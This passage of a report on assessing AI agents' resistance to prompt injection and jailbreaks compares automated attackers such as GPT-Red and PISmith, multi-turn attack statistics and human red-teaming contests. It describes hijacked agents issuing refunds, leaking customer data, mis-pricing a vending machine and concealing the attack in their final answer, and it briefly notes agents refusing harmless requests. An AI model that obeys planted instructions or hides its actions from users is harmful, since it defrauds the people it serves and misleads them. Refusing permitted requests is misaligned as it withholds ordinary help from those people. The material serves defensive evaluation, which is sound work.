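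Part of the 20-point rise probably comes from the choice of cases. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take many more resources, so the team ran them on only 40, picked because they were vulnerable. Fixed attacks would presumably also succeed more often on those 40. If their success rate there were 35%, for example, adapting would account for only about seven points of the rise. Rerunning the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would take few resources and show how much adapting contributes.

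The study may also understate what an attacker could do. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign succeeded in at most 50% of cases in this study, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 71%, 95% and 96% respectively. The target models differed, so the figures don't contradict each other, but this study's attackers may have been weaker.

The comparison is more useful for ranking defences against one set of attackers. Each of the adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the team's own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether its next action serves the user's task. That is a good result compared with 41.8%, but it comes from RETA's developers and uses the same small sets of cases.

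### Cisco: one message or a conversation

A jailbreaker can adapt within a conversation by rephrasing a refused request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts or gradually escalating. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared such multi-turn attacks with single prompts on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

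The seven models below include some figures from coverage by SC Media and DIGIT.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

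Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast look equally safe in the single-turn test. In multi-turn conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest. A buyer comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Nova Micro would reach opposite conclusions from the two columns.

The three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single prompts. This is odd because an attacker with several turns can always open with the best single prompt, so the share of goals achieved on the same requests shouldn't fall. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns. They may use different requests or attack techniques, and the multi-turn figure counts attacks, nearly five per conversation, rather than goals. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal. The changed rankings are good evidence that a single-turn score can't replace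 a multi-turn one, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of extra turns.

Small gaps in the multi-turn column are also uncertain, because each model had only about 97 conversations on average. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, a figure like GPT-5.4's 24.7% could easily be off by eight or nine points.

Switching on reasoning cut the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 points, to 43.5%, a drop far too large for sample size to explain. But reasoning made Claude Opus 4.8 easier to hijack in Anthropic's browser tests, so an assessor has to test the setting the shop uses.

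SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The tests also covered models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so they can't show how much such protection would help. Still, the recommendation to publish success rates by attack strategy would be useful and cost nothing to follow. Within each strategy, the gap between the best and worst model was about 80 to 89 points.

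### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an assessor runs an automated attacker against the shop's assistant for a week and it never gets a refund. The assistant may be robust or the attacker may be weak, and the assessor can't tell which from the 0% success rate alone.

RAISED (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) is a method that trains a model to behave, when its input contains an injection, as the original model would have behaved without one. Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, it reduced the attack success rate on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%.

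The team then tried PISmith, an adaptive attacker trained by reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at exactly zero throughout training. The team could have reported this as a perfect score against adaptive attacks, but it reported no score because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it limited its claims to fixed attacks.

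This was the right decision, and the arithmetic of the training method shows why. Attackers like PISmith write a group of candidate texts and compare them:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The attacking model then learns to write more texts like those with a positive advantage. If every candidate in a group fails, every score equals the average of 0, so no text has a positive advantage and the model learns nothing. If one candidate in 1,000 would work and the program tries eight at a time, about 99.2% of groups will contain no success. A person who happened to find a working text could use it immediately.

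*PISmith* (2026) reports an automated attack that failed because of how the attacker was trained. A standard reinforcement-learning attacker soon stopped trying new kinds of text, so its average reward against Meta-SecAlign-8B stayed near zero. The PISmith attacker, whose training is adjusted to keep it exploring, steadily improved against the same model. An assessor who had run only the standard attacker could have concluded that the model was robust.

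People can also succeed where a program fails. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their online competition collectively broke all of them.

### Showing that the attacker was competent

The simplest check is to run the same attacker, with the same budget, against a copy of the system without the defence. If the attacker gets a refund in 28 of 40 scenarios without the defence and in only one with it, the defence stopped attacks. If the counts are two and zero, the test provides almost no evidence about the defence. The check also catches basic mistakes, such as planted emails that the assistant never opened.

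Passing this check doesn't show that an attacker is adaptive. AgentDojo's attacks would pass, since they succeed against the undefended Gemma model 39.5% of the time, but they are fixed. An attacker can be good at fooling a model and still fail to get past a particular filter.

A harder check is to leave a known hole in the defence and see whether the attacker finds it. The assessor might set the shop's filter to ignore text in scanned receipts, without telling the attacker. If the attacker misses the hole after hundreds of attempts, its failure against the real filter is weak evidence that the filter works. The assessor can also test the attacker on a defence that earlier researchers have broken. If the attacker can't break it, the assessor needs a better attacker.

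The attacker should also succeed at least as often as the best fixed attack, since it could copy that attack. The tailored attack on Progent succeeded less often than the benchmark's standard attack, so it failed this test. The report should show how successes accumulated over the attempts. If the attacker was still breaking new scenarios when the budget ran out, a larger budget would have produced a higher success rate.

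An automated attacker that can use any technique may still miss many successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only one technique, planting text formatted to look like a new turn in the conversation, it succeeded in 64%. An attacker free to use any technique could have used that one, so the 40% figure understated the achievable success rate by at least 24 percentage points. Assessors can guard against this by using some of their attempts for separate searches, each confined to one technique.

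### Counting attacks, counting techniques

In the PIPETTE experiments, PISmith found more working attacks than a rival tool, RL-Hammer, but produced the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. Part of the explanation, according to He and colleagues, is that many successful attacks can be rewordings of one trick.

PISmith had broken 68.75% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer had broken 33.39%. The researchers used two training methods to train copies of two models on each tool's successful attacks, then attacked every copy in three new ways. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack broke in each case.

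| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 8 |

The "three of four" result is weaker than it sounds, because three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. The two collections were also nearly the same size on Llama-8B, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so the Llama-8B rows provide little evidence about whether more attacks help. Most of the evidence against the larger collection therefore comes from the first row.

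The team has some separate evidence for its explanation that the tools repeat themselves. The researchers had a language model sort the attacks by strategy and then rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.20, while PISmith's stayed flat or declined after the early stages. PIPETTE, which rewards an attacker for strategies it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60. A higher score was expected because PIPETTE trains its attacker with this rating. Help Net Security also notes that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgment.

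Damianakis and Psounis describe tests of a tool called ASPIRE with two search strategies. One kept refining attacks that already worked. It succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The other kept looking for new attacks and succeeded only 40.0% of the time, but it found 81 vulnerabilities. An assessor hired to give the shop a repair list would much prefer the second strategy, despite its lower success rate.

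AutoPI therefore reports technique coverage alongside the attack success rate:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one success / techniques in the catalogue

AutoPI uses a catalogue of 34 techniques in six classes. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker tested exceeded 65%. AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it works through the same catalogue used to score the attackers.

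Low coverage can mean that a system resisted most techniques or that the assessor never tried them. A useful report on the shop's assistant would state, for example, that the assessor tried 30 of the 34 techniques and that four worked, and it would name those four. The shop could then see what to fix and what remains untested.

### GPT-Red and the assessor's budget

The strongest automated attackers may now be ones that outsiders can't use. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the Atlas browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, published on 15 July 2026, introduced a more general attacker, trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs (training done after a model has learned to predict text).

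OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The variety of defenders matters because, according to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red relied on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

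OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios, rebuilt from an earlier red-teaming contest, and compared its attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red-teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans did better. However, OpenAI's post doesn't say how many attempts either side was allowed, and a program can easily make more attempts than a person.

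The test most relevant to a shop targeted an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then used its finished attacks on the live machine and got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

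An attacker who can test attacks on a copy needs very few attempts on the real target. The shop might block anyone who sends ten suspicious emails, but that won't stop someone who has built a similar assistant on the same model, tried 5,000 emails on it and sends the shop only the best one. An assessor who tries only as many emails as the shop would allow before blocking the sender could badly underestimate the risk.

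OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now work against it. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence that Sol resists other attacks. In tests Anthropic published the same month, a single indirect injection succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since indirect attacks may be harder to resist, but results from attacks the model didn't train on deserve more weight from a buyer.

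OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. The reason is sound, but it means outside assessors can't repeat the 0.05% result or run an attacker of similar strength. If a small firm finds no weaknesses in a product built on Sol, its attacker may have tried only attacks that GPT-Red found months earlier and that OpenAI has already trained Sol to resist.

Smaller assessors can partly compensate by using AutoPI, which is public and needs no training. With training compute included, each AutoPI attempt takes 0.6 GPU-seconds, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 for three other recent attackers. When Damianakis and Psounis gave the attackers equal computing power rather than equal attempts, AutoPI's best strategy came second on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. They also published the attacks AutoPI generated. Developers can train on these, so assessors should generate new ones.

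An assessor can also partly make up for having less computing power through inside access and a narrower target. GPT-Red has to work against many systems, while the shop's assessor needs to break only one, for a few goals such as getting a refund or a customer's address. With the system prompt, the logs and a copy of the application whose filters can be turned off one at a time, even a weak attacker can learn why each attempt failed, which a stronger attacker without that access would have to guess.

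The assessor could also ask OpenAI to run GPT-Red against a copy of the shop's assistant. OpenAI would be testing its own model, so the assessor should choose the attack goals, keep the full logs and judge independently which attacks succeeded.

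## Human red-teaming competitions: design, results and limits

An assessor who can't train an attacker as strong as GPT-Red can offer people prize money to attack instead. In a public red-teaming competition, the organiser sets up several models or agents, lists harmful things to make them do, and pays the participants who succeed first or most often. An early large competition took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. According to Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023), participants attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions, with the models' identities hidden behind the names of chemical elements. Each task, such as getting a model to claim to be human, earned 20 to 50 points.

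### The 2025 agent challenge

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long contest on agents, whereas the DEF CON tasks concerned what a chatbot would write. The UK government's AISI was the main sponsor, and several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were co-sponsors. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants tried to make anonymous agents do specific forbidden things, such as revealing a secret from the system prompt or making an unauthorised transaction. They could attack through the chat or plant text in the results of the agent's tools. New targets appeared every week, and participants had to write every attack by hand.

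Hiding the models' names makes it harder to target a particular company or reuse attacks known to work on its model. Anyone who tried to identify a model risked disqualification.

A panel of AI judges decided immediately whether each submission had worked, and participants who disagreed could ask AISI's experts for a human review. These appeals mostly correct cases where the judges missed a successful attack, because nobody has a reason to appeal when a failed attack is scored as a success. AISI and its US counterpart calibrated the judges, which should have helped reduce these false successes.

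The prizes totalled $171,800. The main leaderboards counted only one successful attack per participant for each target on each model, so repeating one did not improve a participant's rank. Another $10,000 went to people who found harmless requests that the agents refused.

Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks across 22 models and 44 targets. Attack success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of the models stayed anonymous in the results at their developers' request.

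Despite those low rates, the top five participants on the leaderboard each finished with exactly 924 breaks, which equals 44 targets on 21 models, so they had probably broken everything that counted. A model could stop more than 98% of attempts overall and still fail on every target against the best attackers. A fixed test set can't show this, because its attacks don't change after a failure and nobody invents new techniques during the test.

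Contest results can also go out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned attacks from a contest into a benchmark. The attacks had success rates near 100% against every agent tested, but later Claude models resisted nearly all of them.

### The 2026 competition: causing harm and hiding it

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition on indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

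Each scenario paired an ordinary user task with a planted harmful one, as in AgentDojo. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The user could then miss the deadline.

An attack usually had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A model judge then scored the agent's final answer to the user from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the answer concealed the attack. Each score had to exceed 7. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer rather than a long record of tool calls.

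The attack would succeed under the contest's rules if the shop's support assistant paid the stranger 180 euros and told staff only that a customer had complained about a late parcel. It would fail if the assistant also told them about the payment.

The published rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also passed the check in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the answer passed in about 24% of the attempts where it carried out the harmful action, so its published 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% are more relevant to a shop that mainly fears losing money. Even these may be too low for a thief who doesn't care about being noticed, because participants wrote their attacks to meet both conditions, and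 an attack written only to cause the harmful action might work more often.

In most of the contest described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), an attack counted only if the agent also hid it. Dziemian states this as a rule for the whole contest, but seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program that checked actions and didn't require the agent to hide the attack.

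### Which attacks transfer

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues sampled 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against the 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On other vulnerable models, the same attacks succeeded 25% to 64% of the time.

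The researchers suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. This is plausible, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Participants could develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it for a harder one, so some of the 44 may have started as attacks on weaker models. Opus 4.5 also failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, probably the easier ones, where any attack has a better chance. Comparing attacks that beat strong models with attacks that beat weak ones in the same scenarios would show how much scenario difficulty matters.

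A shop that chooses a cheaper, weaker model can expect attacks developed on the best models to work on its assistant too. An assessor who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a low success rate, which is little evidence that the strong model is secure.

Gray Swan publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, chosen because none of them worked on any closed model in the test. This was responsible, but an assistant built on one of those closed models would probably get a nearly perfect score on these attacks. The public scenarios, which come without most of the attack texts, are more useful to an assessor who can write new attacks.

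An attack that worked once didn't always work again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded, but many of the original successes may still have been luck. The organisers judged each attack on a single run because there were so many submissions. In another contest, Gray Swan required an attack to work in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed.

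### Hazard Hunt, November 2026

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its Hazard Hunt contest ran from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan counted 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks. Break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says its Arena contests collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the headline figures for Hazard Hunt don't separate the two. A shop therefore can't tell from the 0.3% how well GPT-6.1 Terra resists instructions planted in an email.

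| | 2025 agent challenge | 2026 injection competition | Hazard Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 tested, 24 rated |
| Attempts | 1.8 million chats | 271,588 chats | 5.7 million user messages |
| Breaks | 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Breaks per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Range across models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% | 0.3% to 11.4% |

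The number of participants in 2025 comes from Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*. The overall success rates are almost no help in judging whether models have improved, even though they look steady, because the models, the tasks and the unit of counting all changed. For example, a jailbreak that works only on the last message of a ten-message conversation has a success rate of 10% per message and 100% per conversation.

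Only 1,179 of the Hazard Hunt participants, about 26%, broke anything. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% thus combines the results of some very productive attackers with those of more than 3,000 people who never succeeded.

### Why the rate isn't a customer's risk

Participants also choose where to focus their effort, which can change the measured success rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose the shop's assistant has ten weaknesses, and attempts succeed 10% of the time on five of them and 1% of the time on the other five. If attackers spread their attempts evenly, the overall success rate is 5.5%. But if the prizes reward only the first break of each weakness, an attacker might try each one until it works and then move on. That takes about ten attempts for each easy weakness and 100 for each hard one, so ten successes take about 550 attempts and the rate is 1.8%.

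Other contest rules also affect which attacks participants try. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade body, ranks participants partly by success rate, which discourages attacks that are unlikely to work. OpenAI's $500,000 contest for its gpt-oss models in 2025 asked only for previously unreported vulnerabilities. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objects that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known or whether OpenAI had dealt with them. Such a contest could find very little even if the model is still vulnerable to known attacks.

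Many attempts are also near-copies. In the 2026 competition, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a text with one changed character counted as a new attempt. They found 63 almost identical successful attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, all from one person. If that person hadn't entered, the contest might have missed its most widely effective attack. A few people rewording their best attacks could also produce the steady accumulation of successful attacks that Dziemian points out, without finding any new weakness.

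He also warns that 0.5% is a serious rate for an agent that reads thousands of inputs a day, but this is true only if many of those inputs are attacks. If the shop gets 1,000 emails a day and two are attacks, a 0.5% rate means about one success every 100 days. If both attackers send a text that already works half the time against the same model, about one attack a day succeeds. The contest can't show which kind of attacker the shop will face.

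Dziemian and colleagues mostly agree that their rates don't describe real deployments. They call the rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single planted text, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their usual filters. "Upper bound" still seems too strong for an average that includes so many weak attempts. OpenAI rebuilt this contest to test GPT-Red, which broke far more scenarios than people did, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

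### CAISI's case for competitions

CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, takes a more favourable view. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets, and that contests offer "a better opportunity" to measure how defences will hold up against such attackers. CAISI helped plan the analysis of the 2026 competition and receives its data, so it isn't a detached reviewer.

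CAISI is right that contests are realistic, at least compared with fixed test sets, because participants see how the agent reacts and change their approach, as a criminal would. But the 2025 contest banned automated tools, which real attackers can use. It also gave participants instant verdicts on their attacks, which a stranger emailing a shop wouldn't get.

CAISI also thinks contest results can help users compare models, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In the 2026 competition, most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and the order of the models stayed largely stable. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.5% and 8.5%. It could explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), which also ran with different settings, Haiku with thinking on and Sonnet with it off.

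The organiser's interests matter too. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also reports that the company uses Arena data to train its own attacker and its filter. The 2025 rules stated that Gray Swan didn't train its defences on participants' attacks, so the policy may have changed or may differ between contests. Anonymous model names keep participants from favouring a sponsor's model, but the organiser still knows which model each name refers to.

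### A contest for one application

The shop's competition can be smaller than one with 13 models and 464 participants. Its assessor could set up a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a dummy payment system, write ten scenarios and invite 20 people to attack it for two weeks. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest is a useful precedent because it tested particular defences. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) lists spotlighting, a classifier that detects injections and a language model acting as a judge among them. Microsoft gave more points for beating harder levels.

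The assessor should give every participant the same number of attempts at each scenario, which removes much of the distortion caused by letting participants choose their targets. The report can then state how many scenarios were broken at least once and how many participants broke each one. The shop has an urgent problem if 15 of the 20 participants got a refund, whereas if only one did, it still has a problem but most attackers would probably miss it.

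Prizes can be small. In the 2026 competition, the prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a tiny contest with four prizes of $250, while *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a month-long contest by the security company CrowdStrike, offered $100,000. But contests with small prizes depend on people who enjoy the work. Forbes describes a security engineer who started attacking models for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. A little-known business may have to pay testers for their time.

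Checking the results could easily cost more than the prizes. If 20 people make 50 attempts at each of ten scenarios, the assessor must judge 10,000 attempts. A program can check the dummy payments, but if a person has to read 3% of the attempts, at five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. The shop also has to pay for the model's replies and for someone to build the copy.

A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, costs less to start than a competition and continues after the assistant changes. The shop could pay according to the harm an attack could cause, and only for techniques it hasn't seen before, so that nobody earns money by rewording an old email. Someone would still need to read every report, including the useless ones. A bounty can't produce a success rate, because people don't report their failed attempts, and a month without reports may only mean that nobody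 tried.

With either design, the shop should copy the 2025 challenge's prize for finding harmless requests that the agents refused. Otherwise it will hear only about attacks that worked, and the easiest response is to make the assistant refuse more customers. The 2025 rules also kept attacks private for 30 days after the contest ended. The shop would need a similar rule that leaves enough time to fix the assistant and retest it.

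## Robustness in use: incidents, severity and change over time

Contests and automated attackers can show how often attacks on the shop's support assistant succeed. To estimate its losses, the shop also needs to know how many attacks will arrive and what each success can do. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm over a period, which is a reasonable measure of robustness in use:

expected harm = N × p × h

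Here N is the number of attacks, p is the share that succeed and h is the average harm per success. Expected harm can be low because few people attack, because the model resists the attacks, or because a hijacked model can't do much harm.

Published test results are mostly estimates of p. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, for example, describes automated attackers that write emails intended to make an assistant send out private details, such as a passport number, from an invented conversation. The testers measure how often the emails succeed. This helps Google track whether Gemini is becoming more secure, but it doesn't measure how many such emails real users get or how much a leak would harm them.

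### What 20 hijacks cost the shop

Suppose 10,000 hostile emails reach the support assistant in a year and 0.2% of them hijack it. The expected number of hijacks is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20. If each one produces a single refund, and the payment software rejects anything above 200 euros, the expected direct loss is at most 20 × 200 = 4,000 euros.

If the cap is removed and the average fraudulent refund rises to 5,000 euros, the expected loss is 100,000 euros. Attack success rates would not reflect this change, because the model is exactly as hard to hijack as before.

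The cap is also weaker than it looks because it limits each refund, not the total. If a planted email can make the assistant issue ten refunds of 200 euros each, 20 hijacks cost 40,000 euros. An attacker whose email triggers one 200-euro refund half the time could send it 1,000 times and collect 100,000 euros without exceeding the cap. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit on total automatic refunds.

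The calculation changes more fundamentally if the assistant can search every customer's record and one successful email is enough to copy them all. A second theft of the same records adds little harm, so the shop should look at the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares the current model with one that is ten times harder to hijack.

| From 10,000 hostile emails | p = 0.2% | p = 0.02% |
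|---|---|---|
| Expected hijacks | 20 | 2 |
| Maximum expected refund loss, with one capped refund per hijack | 4,000 euros | 400 euros |
| Chance of at least one hijack | Almost 100% | 86% |

The better model cuts the refund loss by 90% but still leaves an 86% chance that somebody copies the records. The last row assumes independent emails, so it overstates the chance if many are copies of one text. To protect the records, the shop would do better to let the assistant open only the record of the customer it is helping.

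By the same arithmetic, if the shop's attackers never adapted, a filter that stopped 99% of the emails that would have worked would cut the expected refund loss to 40 euros and the chance of a stolen database to about 18%, which is worth having. In his reply to Google's post, Willison called a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker keeps looking for one that gets through. He is right about attackers who want the database and can keep trying, since the filter mostly delays them.

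### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An assessor can learn a lot about severity from an application's design before attacking it. In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it to the attacker.

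The support assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up order records and sends replies. An attacker could send an email telling it to include another customer's address in its reply, and the refund cap would not stop this. If ordinary code removes one of the three, this kind of theft fails even when the model obeys the attacker. The code has to remove it completely, though, because an assistant that can't send email may still be able to leak data through a link or an image that loads from the attacker's website.

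The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover everything a hijacked agent can do. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, is broader. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

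Paying a refund changes something, so the rule covers the stranger's 180 euros as well as the stolen address. To comply, the shop could let the assistant read mail and look up orders but have a person approve every refund and reply. It could also give staff a separate session with the refund tool, in which the assistant never reads strangers' mail. The separation would fail if the mail-reading session passed its summaries to the refund session, because a summary can contain the planted instruction.

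The rule is a good design check, but it only counts an agent's properties and doesn't measure how much harm the agent could do. An agent that reads strangers' messages and edits the shop's public website passes if it has no access to private data, yet an attacker could use it to publish a false bank account number. An agent can also break the rule and do little damage if it can only issue five-euro vouchers. The shop still has to work out the worst thing an attacker could do with each tool.

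### The AI Risk Quadrant: 100 agents rated from documents

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ), rated 100 production agents on how exposed they are to attack, how much damage a hijacked agent could do (the "blast radius") and how good their defences are. The project team describes AIRQ as independent and vendor-neutral, but all three lead authors list an affiliation with Adversa AI, a security company, so they have some stake in the subject.

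According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated AI pipeline collects vendors' documents, vulnerability records and published research, then scores each agent in its default configuration. People review the results it flags and approve the final list. AIRQ didn't attack the agents, and Adversa AI's summary, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, describes it as "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". The ratings are therefore a guide to what an agent can reach and which defences have evidence behind them, but they contain no new measurement of p.

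The best-known finding is that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* quotes Neelou's explanation that "independent verification" means evidence from public sources rather than a vendor's confidential documents. Outsiders may therefore have tested some of the unverified defences. If a vendor shows an excellent penetration test only to customers, AIRQ still counts the defence as unverified. The figure is good evidence that buyers can't check most claims from public material, but it doesn't measure how many of the defences work.

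Help Net Security also reports that 98% of the agents have the lethal trifecta. AIRQ judges this by what an agent is able to do and gives no credit for defences, so an agent that blocks nearly every attempt to send data out would still be among the 98%.

The overall AIRQ score needs even more care. With attack surface A, blast radius B and defence controls D, it is:

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

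A higher AIRQ score is supposed to be better, but the formula multiplies everything else by blast radius (B), so the score rises with the damage a hijacked agent could do. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* gives the general-purpose agent Manus 7.36 for attack surface, 8.50 for blast radius and only 2 out of 15 for defences. These combine into a score of about 4.9, which falls in AIRQ's "medium risk" band. If Manus kept the same weak defences but its blast radius dropped to 4, the score would fall to 2.3, or "critical risk". AIRQ is deliberately designed this way to reward capability as well as caution. For estimating expected harm, the combined score is misleading and the separate scores are more useful.

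Some of the report's other findings follow largely from how it builds the scores. Whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but blast radius is a weighted sum of things like running code and changing files. The estimate that sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment) cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6 also comes from ratings, not from attacks on the same agent with and without a sandbox. The advice to require a sandbox is still sensible.

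It is more useful for the shop to know that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. If the shop held each refund for a day and staff caught 15 of the 20 fraudulent ones, the loss would fall from 4,000 euros to 1,000, but the attack success rate against the model would stay at 0.2%.

Neelou and colleagues also report that, excluding monitoring, a vendor's certificates have almost no correlation with its agent's defences. They conclude that certificates such as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover the company and not the agent. That is fair for SOC 2, but AIUC-1 certification applies to a particular agent and includes attacks on it, according to AIRQ's own methodology. The agents' defence scores also come from public documents, so strong defences that vendors keep confidential would weaken the correlation.

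### Three incidents and one early audit

An incident proves that a flaw exists in a particular version of a product. It can't show how common the flaw is, or how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. A product with five published flaws may have attracted more researchers than a product with none. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked closely, but their AIRQ gives an agent a worse attack-surface score when researchers have published successful attacks on it.

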